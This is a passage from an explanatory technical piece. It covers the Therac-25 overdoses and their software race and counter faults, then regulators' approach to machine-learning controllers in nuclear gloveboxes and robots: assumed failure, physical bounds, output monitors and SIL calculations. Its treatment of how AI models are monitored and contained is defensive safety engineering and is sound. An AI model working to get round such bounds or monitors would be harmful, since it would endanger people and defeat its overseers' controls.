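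AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The computer moved the turntable and also checked its position by reading three small switches. The machine still had an interlock system to remove power after a hardware fault, but the software monitored that system and decided how serious each fault was. A "suspend" required a complete reset. After a "pause", the operator could continue by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row, so a pause gave almost none of the protection that latching gives.

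### A correction within eight seconds

In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, noticed that she had typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up to correct it, pressed return to skip through the remaining fields and started the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did. The patient had felt what seemed like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. He died of complications five months later. In April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

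The software ran several tasks at nearly the same time, and they exchanged information through shared variables. One variable held the chosen mode and energy in two bytes. A data-entry routine used one byte to look up the settings for the beam, and a separate task used the other byte to position the turntable. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from AECL's own description:

1. The operator enters "x" and moves the cursor to the bottom line of the screen, which sets a flag that marks the prescription as complete. The data-entry routine loads the X-ray settings and starts to adjust a set of bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
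2. During this wait, a delay routine runs several times. It looks for corrections only while another flag is set, and it clears that flag at the end of its first run. The software misses any correction after that.
3. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom line. The turntable task reads the new value and moves the electron equipment into place, but the beam keeps its X-ray settings.
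4. When the magnets are ready, the data-entry routine finds the prescription marked as complete and hands over to the next phase. No part of the software compares the turntable's position with the beam settings.

The beam was so intense that it overloaded the ion chambers, the sensors that measure the dose. They gave a low reading, so the operator saw an underdose. The shut-off was also slow because it required three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds.

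After the March accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the fault. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the sequence with the operator and found that the fault depended on typing speed. He had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it either until Hager told him to type quickly.

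### A counter that returned to zero

The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The operator had moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then used the "set" instruction, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position.

While the machine waited for the set-up to finish, a test routine ran several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable called Class3, and another routine checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was a single byte, which can count only to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the software skipped the check.

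The operator gave the "set" instruction at such a moment. The machine fired its full 25-million-electronvolt beam at the steel mirror, with neither the target nor the sweeping magnets in place. AECL estimated that each of the operator's two attempts delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads. The prescription was for 86 rads in total. The patient already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications of the overdose.

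AECL corrected the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass. This was easy to do, but the fault was very hard to find by testing. An instruction that falls on a random pass has a 1 in 256 chance of landing on one where Class3 is zero. A tester would have to repeat exactly this situation 766 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, since (255/256)^766 is about 0.05, and nobody had a reason to do that.

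The two faults explain three of the six overdoses. Leveson and Turner found no way to establish which errors caused the others, although Ed Miller of the FDA thought an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985 probably had the same cause as the one in Yakima.

### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. The centre used the machine to teach students, and ever since it arrived, fuses had blown and breakers had tripped whenever a new class started, sometimes three times in a week. The trouble would then disappear for months. Borger found that new students corrected their entries in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections coincided with the blown fuses. The cause was the same fault as in Tyler. Leveson and Turner explain that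 the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

This is good evidence that the protective circuits worked. They probably had to act more times in Chicago alone than there were known overdoses on the Therac-25. Some of the students may have been practising without a patient, but the circuits kept the beam off either way. The comparison has gaps as an experiment, however, because it covers the fast-correction fault but not the counter fault, which may not have existed on the Therac-20, and because the machines also differed in their accelerators and in other parts of their software. The Therac-20's advantage came from circuits that worked independently of the computer, since hardware that relied on the same program would have failed along with it.

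### Stopping the beam after one pulse

The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and required a corrective plan, which went through five revisions. AECL repaired the software and added a hardware single-pulse shutdown circuit. The accelerator produces its beam in short pulses, and ion chambers measure each one. The circuit compares the chambers' signals with a fixed threshold. If a pulse is too strong, it stops the beam by blocking the trigger of the modulator, which powers the pulses. Only administrative staff can reset the circuit, so an operator can't dismiss the trip with a keypress.

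AECL also changed the software to react to a single high reading instead of three. The circuit, however, stops the beam even if the software fails. It responds to an excessive pulse whether the cause is a mistaken setting, an undiscovered program error or a failed component. Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official who wrote in February 1987 that the agency could not possibly find all of the software's potential failure modes. Miller likewise argued that testing was unlikely to reveal every error that depends on the precise timing of an operator's actions, and that designers therefore had to prevent the catastrophic result.

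The circuit still lets the first bad pulse through, and its threshold must be below the level at which the ion chambers overload. It also depends on where the chambers are. On the Therac-25 they were on the turntable, and the field-light position had none because nobody expected a beam there, so the circuit might have had little to measure in the Yakima accident. An AECL manager told the FDA that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima accident, but did not say which ones.

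The FDA asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable, and the final plan prevented the beam from starting in the field-light position or between positions. AECL also added a potentiometer, a simple electrical sensor that showed exactly where the turntable was. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended a potentiometer in September 1985, sixteen months before the last overdose, and Canada's radiation regulator had asked for an independent position interlock that November, but AECL installed neither at the time.

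Some hospitals added their own safeguards without waiting for AECL. The Halifax hospital fitted a fixed ion chamber that monitored the dose and pulses, and the Vancouver hospital added an interlock that checked the electron gun's current. AECL called the Vancouver interlock redundant, but the other users disagreed.

### Why a simple circuit earns more trust

According to Leveson and Turner, a practical reason to prefer hardware protection is that it generally has far fewer ways to fail than software, so engineers can guard against them more easily. A switch can stick, a wire can break and a contact can weld, and an engineer can ask what the machine would do in each case. The Therac-25's software had many possible sequences of events, and some were dangerous only if the operator pressed a key within a few seconds or at one exact moment.

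For the same reason, hardware is easier to test. Leveson's *The Therac-25* (2017), a retrospective thirty years after the accidents, recalls that engineers could test mostly electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove design errors before use, leaving only random failures from wear. Software doesn't wear out, but a design error is present in every copy from the start and can stay harmless until particular conditions trigger it. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book *Safeware*, notes that the Therac-25's software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. AECL took this reliability as evidence of safety.

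The software's position check was also weak because it shared data with the program it was supposed to guard. The set-up routine changed a variable, Class3, that determined whether the check ran, so a mistake in that routine disabled the check. A turntable switch wired directly into the beam's trigger circuit does not depend on such a variable, although it can fail in other ways.

AECL's later safety analysis supports this preference. An outside consultant inspected the code that swept the beam and selected its energy, and found no path through the code that would make it behave incorrectly. But the code was complex and time was short, so the inspection could not give high confidence. AECL therefore added interlocks for both functions that did not depend on the computer.

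### Faults that protection hides

The Therac-20's circuits protected patients, but they also hid the software fault. The Chicago centre replaced fuses for as long as it had the machine, and nobody traced the cause until people had died after treatment on the Therac-25. AECL had reused Therac-20 routines for the Therac-25's electron mode. The Therac-20 had injured nobody, partly because its hardware blocked the routines' errors. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the two machines shared these routines.

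Leveson concludes that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context. Instructions that are harmless in a machine with protective circuits can be lethal when those circuits are removed. A good safety record is therefore evidence about the whole machine, and an engineer who removes an interlock because it never seems necessary may be removing the reason for the good record.

This is a drawback of protection, but hardly a reason to omit it, since without the circuits people would have discovered the fault through injuries. The better response is to record every trip and look for its cause. Borger only had to notice that the fuses blew when new students arrived and then try their key sequences himself.

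### When the hardware fails

Accidents on other radiotherapy machines show that electrical protection can fail as badly as software. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004) examines five overdoses at a Polish hospital in February 2001. The accelerator was a Polish version of the French Neptune, and the Therac-6 was also a version of a CGR machine called the Neptune.

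After a power cut, staff restarted the machine without knowing that a fuse in the dose monitors' power supply had failed. The monitors sent too weak a signal, so a control circuit raised the electron gun's current to compensate. The display showed about a third of the normal dose rate, while the true rate was many times too high. A cap on the gun's current was one of two safeguards that should have limited the damage, but it was set too high to help. According to the IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction*, staff had raised the cap in response to the low reading.

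The other safeguard was an interlock that tested the dose monitors before each start. Its warning signal had to pass through a single diode, which had broken and left an open circuit, so the warning never arrived and the panel showed a green light. Unlike a break in a motor's contactor loop, this one left the machine ready to run without the protection. Nobody noticed until the fuse failed as well. The patients should have received 2 to 2.5 grays per session (one gray is 100 rads). Measurements on bone samples from three of them indicated doses as high as 60 to 80 grays.

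The broken diode was a simple and well-known kind of fault, but the start-up test could not detect it. Later international standards for such accelerators require that a failure in any part of an interlock stops the irradiation. They also require that the protection against an excessive dose rate can be tested before or between treatments.

An accident in Spain killed more people than all the Therac-25 overdoses. In December 1990, a short-circuited transistor and a faulty repair left an accelerator at its maximum electron energy, whatever energy the staff selected. A meter on the control panel showed the maximum energy, but the staff thought its needle was stuck. They treated 27 patients in ten days, and the IAEA attributes 15 deaths to the overexposure.

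### More than missing interlocks

Leveson and Turner blame the Therac-25 accidents on several factors rather than a single cause: overconfidence in the software, the removal of interlocks, poor software engineering, unrealistic risk assessments and weak follow-up of incidents.

Better follow-up might have prevented several of the overdoses without any new hardware. After the first one, in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without sweeping the beam. Engineers replied three days later that it could not. When the Yakima hospital reported a suspicious burn in January 1986, AECL answered that its machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it already knew about the Hamilton overdose. The Tyler physicist remembered getting a similar answer after the March accident. His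 hospital resumed using the machine on April 7, and a second patient was overdosed there four days later.

AECL's own calculations made it more confident in the machine's safety. Its 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors, but it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. After the Hamilton accident, the company could not reproduce the fault but suspected a turntable switch. It changed the switch arrangement and claimed that the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. The Yakima physicist later cited this claim as one reason the hospital had not suspected an overdose in its first burned patient.

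Frequent harmless stops also made operators less careful. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. She had little chance of noticing one in March 1986 because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

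In her retrospective, Leveson finds that engineers still often replace hardware interlocks with software, in aircraft and nuclear plants as well as in medical devices. She adds that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them. She and Turner made almost the same remark in 1993. To find out whether a machine has the Therac-20's kind of protection, an engineer has to trace the trip signal from the sensor to the part that cuts the power and check for software along the way.

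Leveson wants protection against software errors both in the software and in the rest of the system, not in hardware alone. She also considers the Therac-25 unusual, because nearly all the software-related accidents she knows of came from mistaken requirements, where the program did what its designers had asked for. An independent circuit can also help prevent such accidents, provided its own designers have not made the same mistake about what is dangerous.

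## A robotic glovebox and what nuclear regulators accept as proof of safety

In 2023, a group of British nuclear engineers and regulators considered a robot controlled by a machine-learning model. They decided that they could not estimate the model's reliability as a number, although the manufacturer of the Therac-25 had given a failure probability for its computer. They advised designers to assume that the model will fail wherever a failure could do serious harm, and to make the rest of the equipment safe even when it does.

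The robot was meant for a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with long gloves fixed into its wall so that a technician can handle dangerous material without letting any of it out. Two regulators, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, ran the exercise as a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies and regulators explore together what evidence a new technology would need. The participants discussed a mock safety case in a series of workshops. Their findings, which are not formal regulatory positions, are in the regulators' *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*.

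### A box that withstands its robot

Technicians currently process the highly radioactive material by hand. The participants considered two ways of using robot arms instead. In one, a person steers the arms from a distance and the model applies force through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the model carries out the whole task while a person supervises remotely. The arms may hold tools in both cases. The main hazards are a leak, which would also create a lot of radioactive waste, and harm to the operator.

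For autonomous operation, the key engineering change the participants named was replacing the glovebox with a containment that withstands every postulated fault force from the arm. Like a steel end stop, this simple limiter works whatever caused the bad movement. The participants also discussed weaker arms and a design in which the arms cannot hit the containment.

The wall is designed to withstand only the forces that its engineers thought of. A steady push is the easiest force to calculate and often the smallest. The arm in the motor example could strike a hard object with almost twenty times the force of its steady push. For the glovebox, an engineer would have to consider the arm at full speed, with the heaviest load and the sharpest tool it can pick up. This is still much easier than predicting what the model will do, because an engineer can measure the arm's mass, speed and motor torque.

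A strong wall also doesn't control what happens inside the glovebox. In notes from the first workshop, participants asked whether the robot might be strong enough to change the form of the material, or might introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons and can help to start a chain reaction. They also asked whether there is a safe state at all. They wanted the equipment to enter one automatically after a fault and give the operator enough time to decide what to do next. But stopping an arm while it is pouring powder from one vessel into another may cause a spill.

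The participants therefore suggested further measures inside the containment. A conventional system could confirm each movement separately, and another could look for unexpected effects, such as more dust or waste than usual. The participants also recommended freezing the model so that it does not keep learning while it works.

### Why the model has no failure probability

The participants thought that giving a model reliability figures could encourage the wrong behaviour. They noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, the usual grade for protective equipment, had failed. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they advised setting the model's failure probability to 1.

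At first sight, testing should provide a better figure. If a model completes n test tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure probability per task is below p, provided that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 29 tests for p = 0.1 and 2,995 for p = 0.001. A simulator could probably run that many in a few days, so the number of tests is not the main obstacle.

The main obstacle is that the formula only holds if the tests are a fair sample of the real work. The glovebox participants warned that small changes, such as ageing motors or different lighting, could significantly alter a model's performance. Adelard, the safety consultancy that prepared the mock safety case in 2023, describes a further obstacle in its report for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such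 as the highest permitted temperature, because they understand the program well enough to predict what it does in between. A learned model can go wrong far from any boundary. Retraining it to correct one error also changes its behaviour on unrelated inputs, so the testers have to start again. Adelard concludes that a model cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software.

Assuming a failure probability of 1 is extreme, because it treats a model that fails once in a million tasks like one that fails every time. ONR and the Environment Agency describe it as a reasonable level of conservatism until better methods exist. It can be expensive, since the owner may pay for a stronger containment than a good model would need. But the strength calculation for the containment stays valid when someone retrains the model, as long as the arm and its tools stay the same.

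Under this assumption, the designer expects failures but does not know how many there will be in a year. That number matters a great deal for a cut-out but hardly at all for a wall, unless repeated blows weaken the wall.

### Putting trust in the architecture

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) make a similar argument in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, published in September 2024. The paper sets out principles and is neither a requirement nor official guidance in any of the three countries.

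Its argument also starts from the lack of any method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. The regulators add that most AI systems have far too many internal states for testing alone to give any significant assurance. Like HSE, they prefer the simplest technology that will do the job. The device that limits a neural network's output can be simple even though the network is not. The regulators say that trust may rest in "the wider system architecture rather than the AI component itself" if conventional systems limit the model's inputs and outputs, and every output they allow is safe.

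How much this matters depends on how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the model is. If a model helps to design a safety system, its errors could be serious, but engineers have time to check its work. If it controls the plant directly, a person may not be able to check each output in time. The regulators say that in this case either the AI has to function properly or something more robust has to contain its failures. Nobody can yet demonstrate that the AI will function properly, so designers have to contain its failures. In some uses, conventional equipment cannot intervene effectively, and the regulators say that a model would then be very hard to justify if a failure could have very serious consequences.

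In the joint paper, the regulators also mention a glovebox, and they are less worried about it than the participants in 2023 were. They suggest that the risk of the AI damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose for operators, but they give no figures. If the designer has to assume that the model fails, the risk of damage is negligible only when the arm is too weak to break through the wall or the wall is strong enough to stop it. The two views are therefore compatible for a well-designed containment, but the lower dose alone would not justify putting a powerful arm in an ordinary glovebox.

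### Three arguments for using a model

Adelard turns this general approach into three claims that an operator could make in a safety case:

1. The equipment can tolerate any failure of the model, because no output it can produce leads to a hazard.
2. The model could cause a hazard, but other components or people prevent it.
3. The model could cause a hazard, but it removes or reduces larger risks, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

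An operator can use different claims for different hazards. For the glovebox, the first claim could cover damage to the containment and the second could cover dropped containers. British law also requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so even when a risk is tolerable, they must justify not choosing a safer option.

The second claim depends on detecting when the model has gone wrong. Adelard distinguishes monitors that check whether the surroundings still match those the model was trained for, monitors of the model's internal state, and monitors of its outputs. Internal-state monitors are the least convincing because they usually rely on the model's own calculations, such as a confidence score, and so aren't independent of it. Output monitors can be much simpler, and Adelard gives the example of interlocks on valve positions in a cooling system. If the monitor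 hands control to a person, that person also has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time.

The third claim is the hardest to support with evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that manual work in a glovebox gives the technicians a combined dose of 2 millisieverts a year, and freeing a jammed robot gives a repair team 5. The robot then reduces the total dose only if it jams less than once every two and a half years. The operator therefore needs to know how often the model will jam the arm, and the regulators say nobody can calculate that kind of number in advance. Experience with harmless material could provide an estimate, but the estimate would be less reliable if the real material behaves differently. Adelard says it is infeasible to justify automation if recovering from a failure is far more dangerous than the task itself and nobody can show that the model is reliable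 enough.

### Bounds that a random number generator would pass

The first claim is the closest to a purely physical limit. Adelard describes three kinds of bound on a model's output. The output's format can limit it, as when the model can only produce 16-bit whole numbers. Conventional software or hardware can cap a value at a fixed maximum. A physical component can also limit the effect of the output, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a certain flow rate.

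If a tank has an open drain that always carries away at least 20 litres a minute, and a mechanical stop limits the inlet valve to 15 litres a minute, the tank cannot overflow, whatever valve position the model requests. No system has to check whether a request is correct, and the plant keeps running in every case. The proof depends only on the valve, the drain and the supply pressure. It would fail if the drain became blocked, so an engineer still has to inspect the drain.

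Two valves are already harder to make safe than one. Suppose one valve supplies hot water to a shower, the other supplies cold, and each has a stop at 10 litres a minute. Even if both stops work, the model can scald someone by opening the hot valve fully and closing the cold one. Adelard therefore requires proof that every combination of values within the permitted ranges is safe. Ten valves with ten positions each have ten billion combinations, and testing one every second would take more than 300 years. An engineer can avoid testing them all if a simple rule covers every combination, for example if the total flow can never exceed what the drain carries, but many plants have no such rule.

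Adelard notes that a model can be more sensitive to input noise than conventional control, which may make its output oscillate even when the real conditions are constant. These changes can do damage even when every value is in range, as the voltage jumps did when they broke the wheel of Xu and Tran's cart. The designer may therefore also need a filter or a limit on how fast the output can change.

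For these reasons, Adelard expects the first claim to work only for simple output spaces or for equipment with physical constraints. Its examples are a model that adjusts control settings within a fixed range, and a robot that cannot leave an enclosed area or cause harm within it. Many models are attractive because they can do much more than this, so tighter bounds make the safety argument easier but remove some of the benefit.

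Even a perfect bound is no evidence of the model's quality. Adelard points out that a random number generator with the same bounds would be just as free of immediate hazards. In the tank example, random valve positions would never cause an overflow, but the water level would wander and the process downstream might stop every few hours. The operator therefore has to show separately that the model does the job well, and better than a conventional controller would.

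This makes bounds useful, although it is sometimes seen as a weakness. If the safety argument holds when the model outputs random numbers, it also holds when the model is badly trained or has been altered by an attacker, as long as the attacker cannot change the bound itself. The evidence that the model does its job well can then be much weaker, because the model's mistakes would delay production rather than kill people.

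### Weld pictures and radioactive waste

ONR ran a second sandbox between September 2025 and March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), published that April, covers models that look for defects in X-ray images of welds and models that help to characterise or sort nuclear waste. It does not return to the glovebox. All of these models learn from labelled examples, do a single task and stop learning before they go into use.

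The weld model's numerical target does not contradict the finding from 2023, because the target is modest and the safety of the plant does not rest on it alone. The model should find 90 percent of serious defects, at a confidence level of 95 percent, which is the current industry standard. By the formula above, a test in which it found all of 29 representative defects would be enough to support this. The target is far less demanding than the failure rates that engineers expect of protective equipment, and ONR describes the inspection as one of several independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before harm arises.

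In one of the waste projects, a model picks out particular items by sight, and a separate gamma detector without any AI measures whether they are radioactive. This physical check is independent of the model's because a camera and a gamma detector respond to different properties of an object. As ONR describes it, however, the detector checks the items that the model has identified. The model's detection performance is about 80 percent. If this means that it finds 800 out of 1,000 relevant items, the detector can correct mistakes among the items it is shown but cannot correct the 200 that the model missed. The existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category, and the project aims to match this while working faster. To do so, it will have to check the remaining items in some other way.

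The report adds little to the theory of physical limits, but it records a change in ONR's attitude. ONR now sees indications that suitable architecture may allow operators to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. It also found no fundamental reason why the proposed projects would be incompatible with existing regulation, though whether they meet the requirements will depend on the detailed designs.

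ONR also suggests starting with strict controls, some of which operators could remove once experience shows that they are unnecessarily burdensome. This is sensible for controls that only duplicate work, but the Therac-20 shows why a history of safe operation is not a good reason to remove a physical limit.

### Where the standards stand

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for protective systems that use electronics or software. It relies on a traditional process in which engineers write down what a system must do, build it accordingly and check each step. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, AI developers use very different methods from those the conventional standards recommend. They have to fill the resulting gap with other safety arguments.

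The guidance proposes ten "pillars" for such an argument, including hazard analysis, system architecture, training data, security and human factors. The IET intends them to be used with IEC 61508 and warns that following the guidance alone may not satisfy the law. The pillars are mostly lists of things to consider, so they help an engineer notice what is missing from a safety case but do not provide a failure probability for the model.

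ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers the same subject internationally. It is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. The report classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can apply to them, and classifies uses of AI by the role it plays in a safety function. One category covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. A model that operates a machine and sometimes triggers its cut-out seems to belong there.

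ISO and IEC planned to follow this report in 2026 with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements. In March 2026, Adelard still listed only the older report in its overview of international standards. CNSC, ONR and NRC predicted in 2024 that the nuclear industry was unlikely to have agreed AI standards soon, and recommended starting from existing nuclear standards. In practice, engineers can calculate the reliability of a relay or a shutdown valve by established methods, but they have to argue for the reliability of the model case by case.

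### How often a cut-out fails when it is needed

IEC 61508 grades a protective function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. It uses one scale for protection that rarely has to act and another for protection that acts more than once a year or works continuously.

| Level | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
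| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose a cut-out suffers dangerous failures that nobody notices, such as welded contacts, at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A technician tests it once a year, so the interval T between tests is 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the cut-out almost certainly works. The chance that it has failed then grows steadily and reaches about λT, or 0.00876, just before the next test. A demand can come at any time in the year, so the average chance of finding the cut-out broken is half of this:

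probability of failure on demand = λT / 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

This probability falls in the SIL 2 band. If the model issues a dangerous command once every ten years, the cut-out fails to stop it about once every 2,300 years. Monthly tests would reduce the probability by a factor of twelve, to about 0.0004, assuming each test finds every fault and causes no new ones. The calculation covers only random hardware failures. IEC 61508 also has requirements for design and development, so a low probability is not enough by itself to achieve a given SIL.

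The regulators' approach is workable because the formula does not include the model's reliability. The model affects only how often demands occur. An engineer can estimate λ from records of similar relays and choose T.

### Why a second cut-out helps less than expected

A designer might add a second, identical cut-out, either of which can stop the machine. If the two fail independently, both have to be broken at the same time for the protection to fail. Averaged over the year, the probability is

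(λT)² / 3 = 0.00876² / 3 ≈ 0.000026

This would be about 170 times better than a single cut-out. But identical devices often fail for the same reason. They may come from the same faulty batch, overheat in the same cabinet, or have the same wrong threshold because one technician set both. Suppose that 10 percent of the dangerous failures are common-cause failures that disable both cut-outs. The probability then has two parts:

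(0.9 × λT)² / 3 + 0.1 × λT / 2 ≈ 0.000021 + 0.000438 = 0.00046

Two cut-outs together are only about 9.5 times less likely to fail than one. Nearly all of the remaining failure probability comes from shared causes, so a third identical cut-out would hardly help if the same causes disable it too. Reducing the shared 10 percent would help more, for example by combining a current cut-out with a mechanical stop, which has no contacts to weld and no threshold to set wrongly.

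The same reasoning applies to models, but nobody knows the percentage. Adelard warns that sharing a task among many identical AI systems may bring little benefit if one systematic fault makes them all fail. Training each copy on slightly different data might make their errors less alike, but the effect is unpredictable, and a mistake in the requirements would still affect every copy. CNSC, ONR and NRC raise the same concern about AI systems installed at several reactors.

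### When the model sets off the protection too often

The formula λT/2 gives the chance that a single demand finds the cut-out broken. Multiplying this chance by the number of demands in a year gives the number of accidents in a year, but only while demands are rare. At 100 demands a year, the result is 0.44 accidents a year, or one every 2.3 years. This cannot be right, because the cut-out fails only about once in 114 years and stops every dangerous command until then.

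An accident happens when the cut-out fails and a demand arrives before the next test. If demands come at random at an average rate D, and someone repairs the cut-out after each accident, the accident rate is approximately

λ × (1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT))

The table compares this with the simple multiplication for the same cut-out and yearly test.

| Demands per year | Simple multiplication: one accident every | Better estimate: one accident every |
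|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,280 years | 2,360 years |
| 1 | 228 years | 310 years |
| 10 | 23 years | 127 years |
| 100 | 2.3 years | 115 years |

The simple formula overestimates the accident rate when demands are frequent. Even by the better estimate, though, a poor model that makes 100 dangerous commands a year causes accidents about 20 times as often as one that makes a dangerous command once a decade, with the same cut-out. The yearly test is also almost useless for the poor model, because once the cut-out breaks, the next demand arrives within days and causes an accident, long before the technician comes.

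For this reason, IEC 61508 uses the failure rate per hour when demands are frequent. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour falls in the SIL 1 band, so the cut-out that reached SIL 2 with a good model reaches only SIL 1 with a bad one. Even SIL 1 may be too generous, because the calculation treats λ as fixed, while every trip wears the contacts a little.

CNSC, ONR and NRC give an example of how a model could cause such a problem without controlling anything. The model analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more spurious trips, each of which may also shut down the reactor, and this places "undue demand on the reactor safety systems". A first assessment could rate the model as unimportant to safety because it only gives advice about a machine outside the reactor. Adelard suggests that a model could also reduce the load on the protection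 systems by recognising faults early, although it would lose this advantage if it caused too many spurious trips itself.

A designer therefore needs to assume a demand rate as well as a failure probability of 1 for the model. If nobody can predict that rate, the designer has to limit it or choose protection that does not depend on it. The glovebox's strong containment does not depend on it, because a wall that withstands the hardest blow will not already be broken, unnoticed, when the next one comes, provided that someone inspects it for cracks. With a cut-out, the designer can add a limiter upstream so that fewer commands reach the threshold, or make the machine stay off after a few trips until an engineer has found the cause. Keeping the machine off caps the number of demands directly, even if the model never improves.

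## Force limits and power removal on robots with learned control

The glovebox wall works because nobody shares the box with the robot. Many factory robots now work within reach of people, so engineers have to limit how hard a robot can hit or squeeze someone and how long its motors can take to lose power. These limits have to hold no matter what computes the robot's movements. Gao and colleagues point out that a target can go out of date before the robot acts on it. If a robot is reaching for a cup and someone has put a hand where the cup was, the model may not react in time, but the limit on force still applies.

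### How fast an arm may hit someone

A cut-out that estimates force from motor current can limit only the arm's steady push. The arm in the motor example could swing at 4.7 metres a second without tripping it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people, therefore distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot presses on or traps part of the body, from transient contact, in which it bumps into someone who can recoil.

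The limits on contact force and pressure are based on pain. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* describes a University of Mainz study that tested 100 people to find the force and pressure at which pain begins in 29 regions of the body. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers drew up the first requirements, which later went into the specification for collaborative robots. The requirements are now part of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* dates the current edition of that standard to February 2025.

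To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. When the force reaches its limit F, the spring holds the energy F²/2k. The collision supplies ½μv², where v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other. The reduced mass μ combines the robot's effective mass m_R with that of the body part, m_H:

1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

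F²/2k = ½μv², so v = F / √(μk)

The specification estimates m_R as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 4-kilogram load therefore counts as 14 kilograms. For the chest, the specification gives an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a transient limit of 280 N, which is twice the quasi-static limit. The reduced mass is 10.4 kilograms, and the highest permitted speed is

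v = 280 / √(10.4 × 25,000) = 0.55 metres a second

At this speed the collision puts 1.6 joules into the chest and compresses it by about 11 millimetres. The same arm has different speed limits for other parts of the body.

| Body part | Transient limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.55 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.68 m/s |
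| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |

In ISO/TS 15066, the abdomen has the lowest stiffness and the skull has the highest, which Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits* gives as 150 newtons per millimetre. A robot may strike the hand at a higher speed than the chest, although the hand is stiffer, because the hand is light and the blow pushes it away.

If the arm comes down on a hand lying on a table, the hand cannot move away. Its effective mass is then practically infinite, so μ rises to the full 14 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to 0.27 metres a second, a fifth of the tabulated value. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022) extends the specification's model to estimate forces and permissible speeds for this kind of accident.

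Under the same formula, a lighter arm may move faster. If the effective mass falls from 14 to 3.5 kilograms, the speed limit for contact with the chest rises from 0.55 to 0.99 metres a second. The small arm in the motor example has an effective mass of 0.31 kilograms at its tip, so its speed limit is 3.2 metres a second. At 4.7 metres a second it would hit the chest with about 410 N, almost 50% above the force limit.

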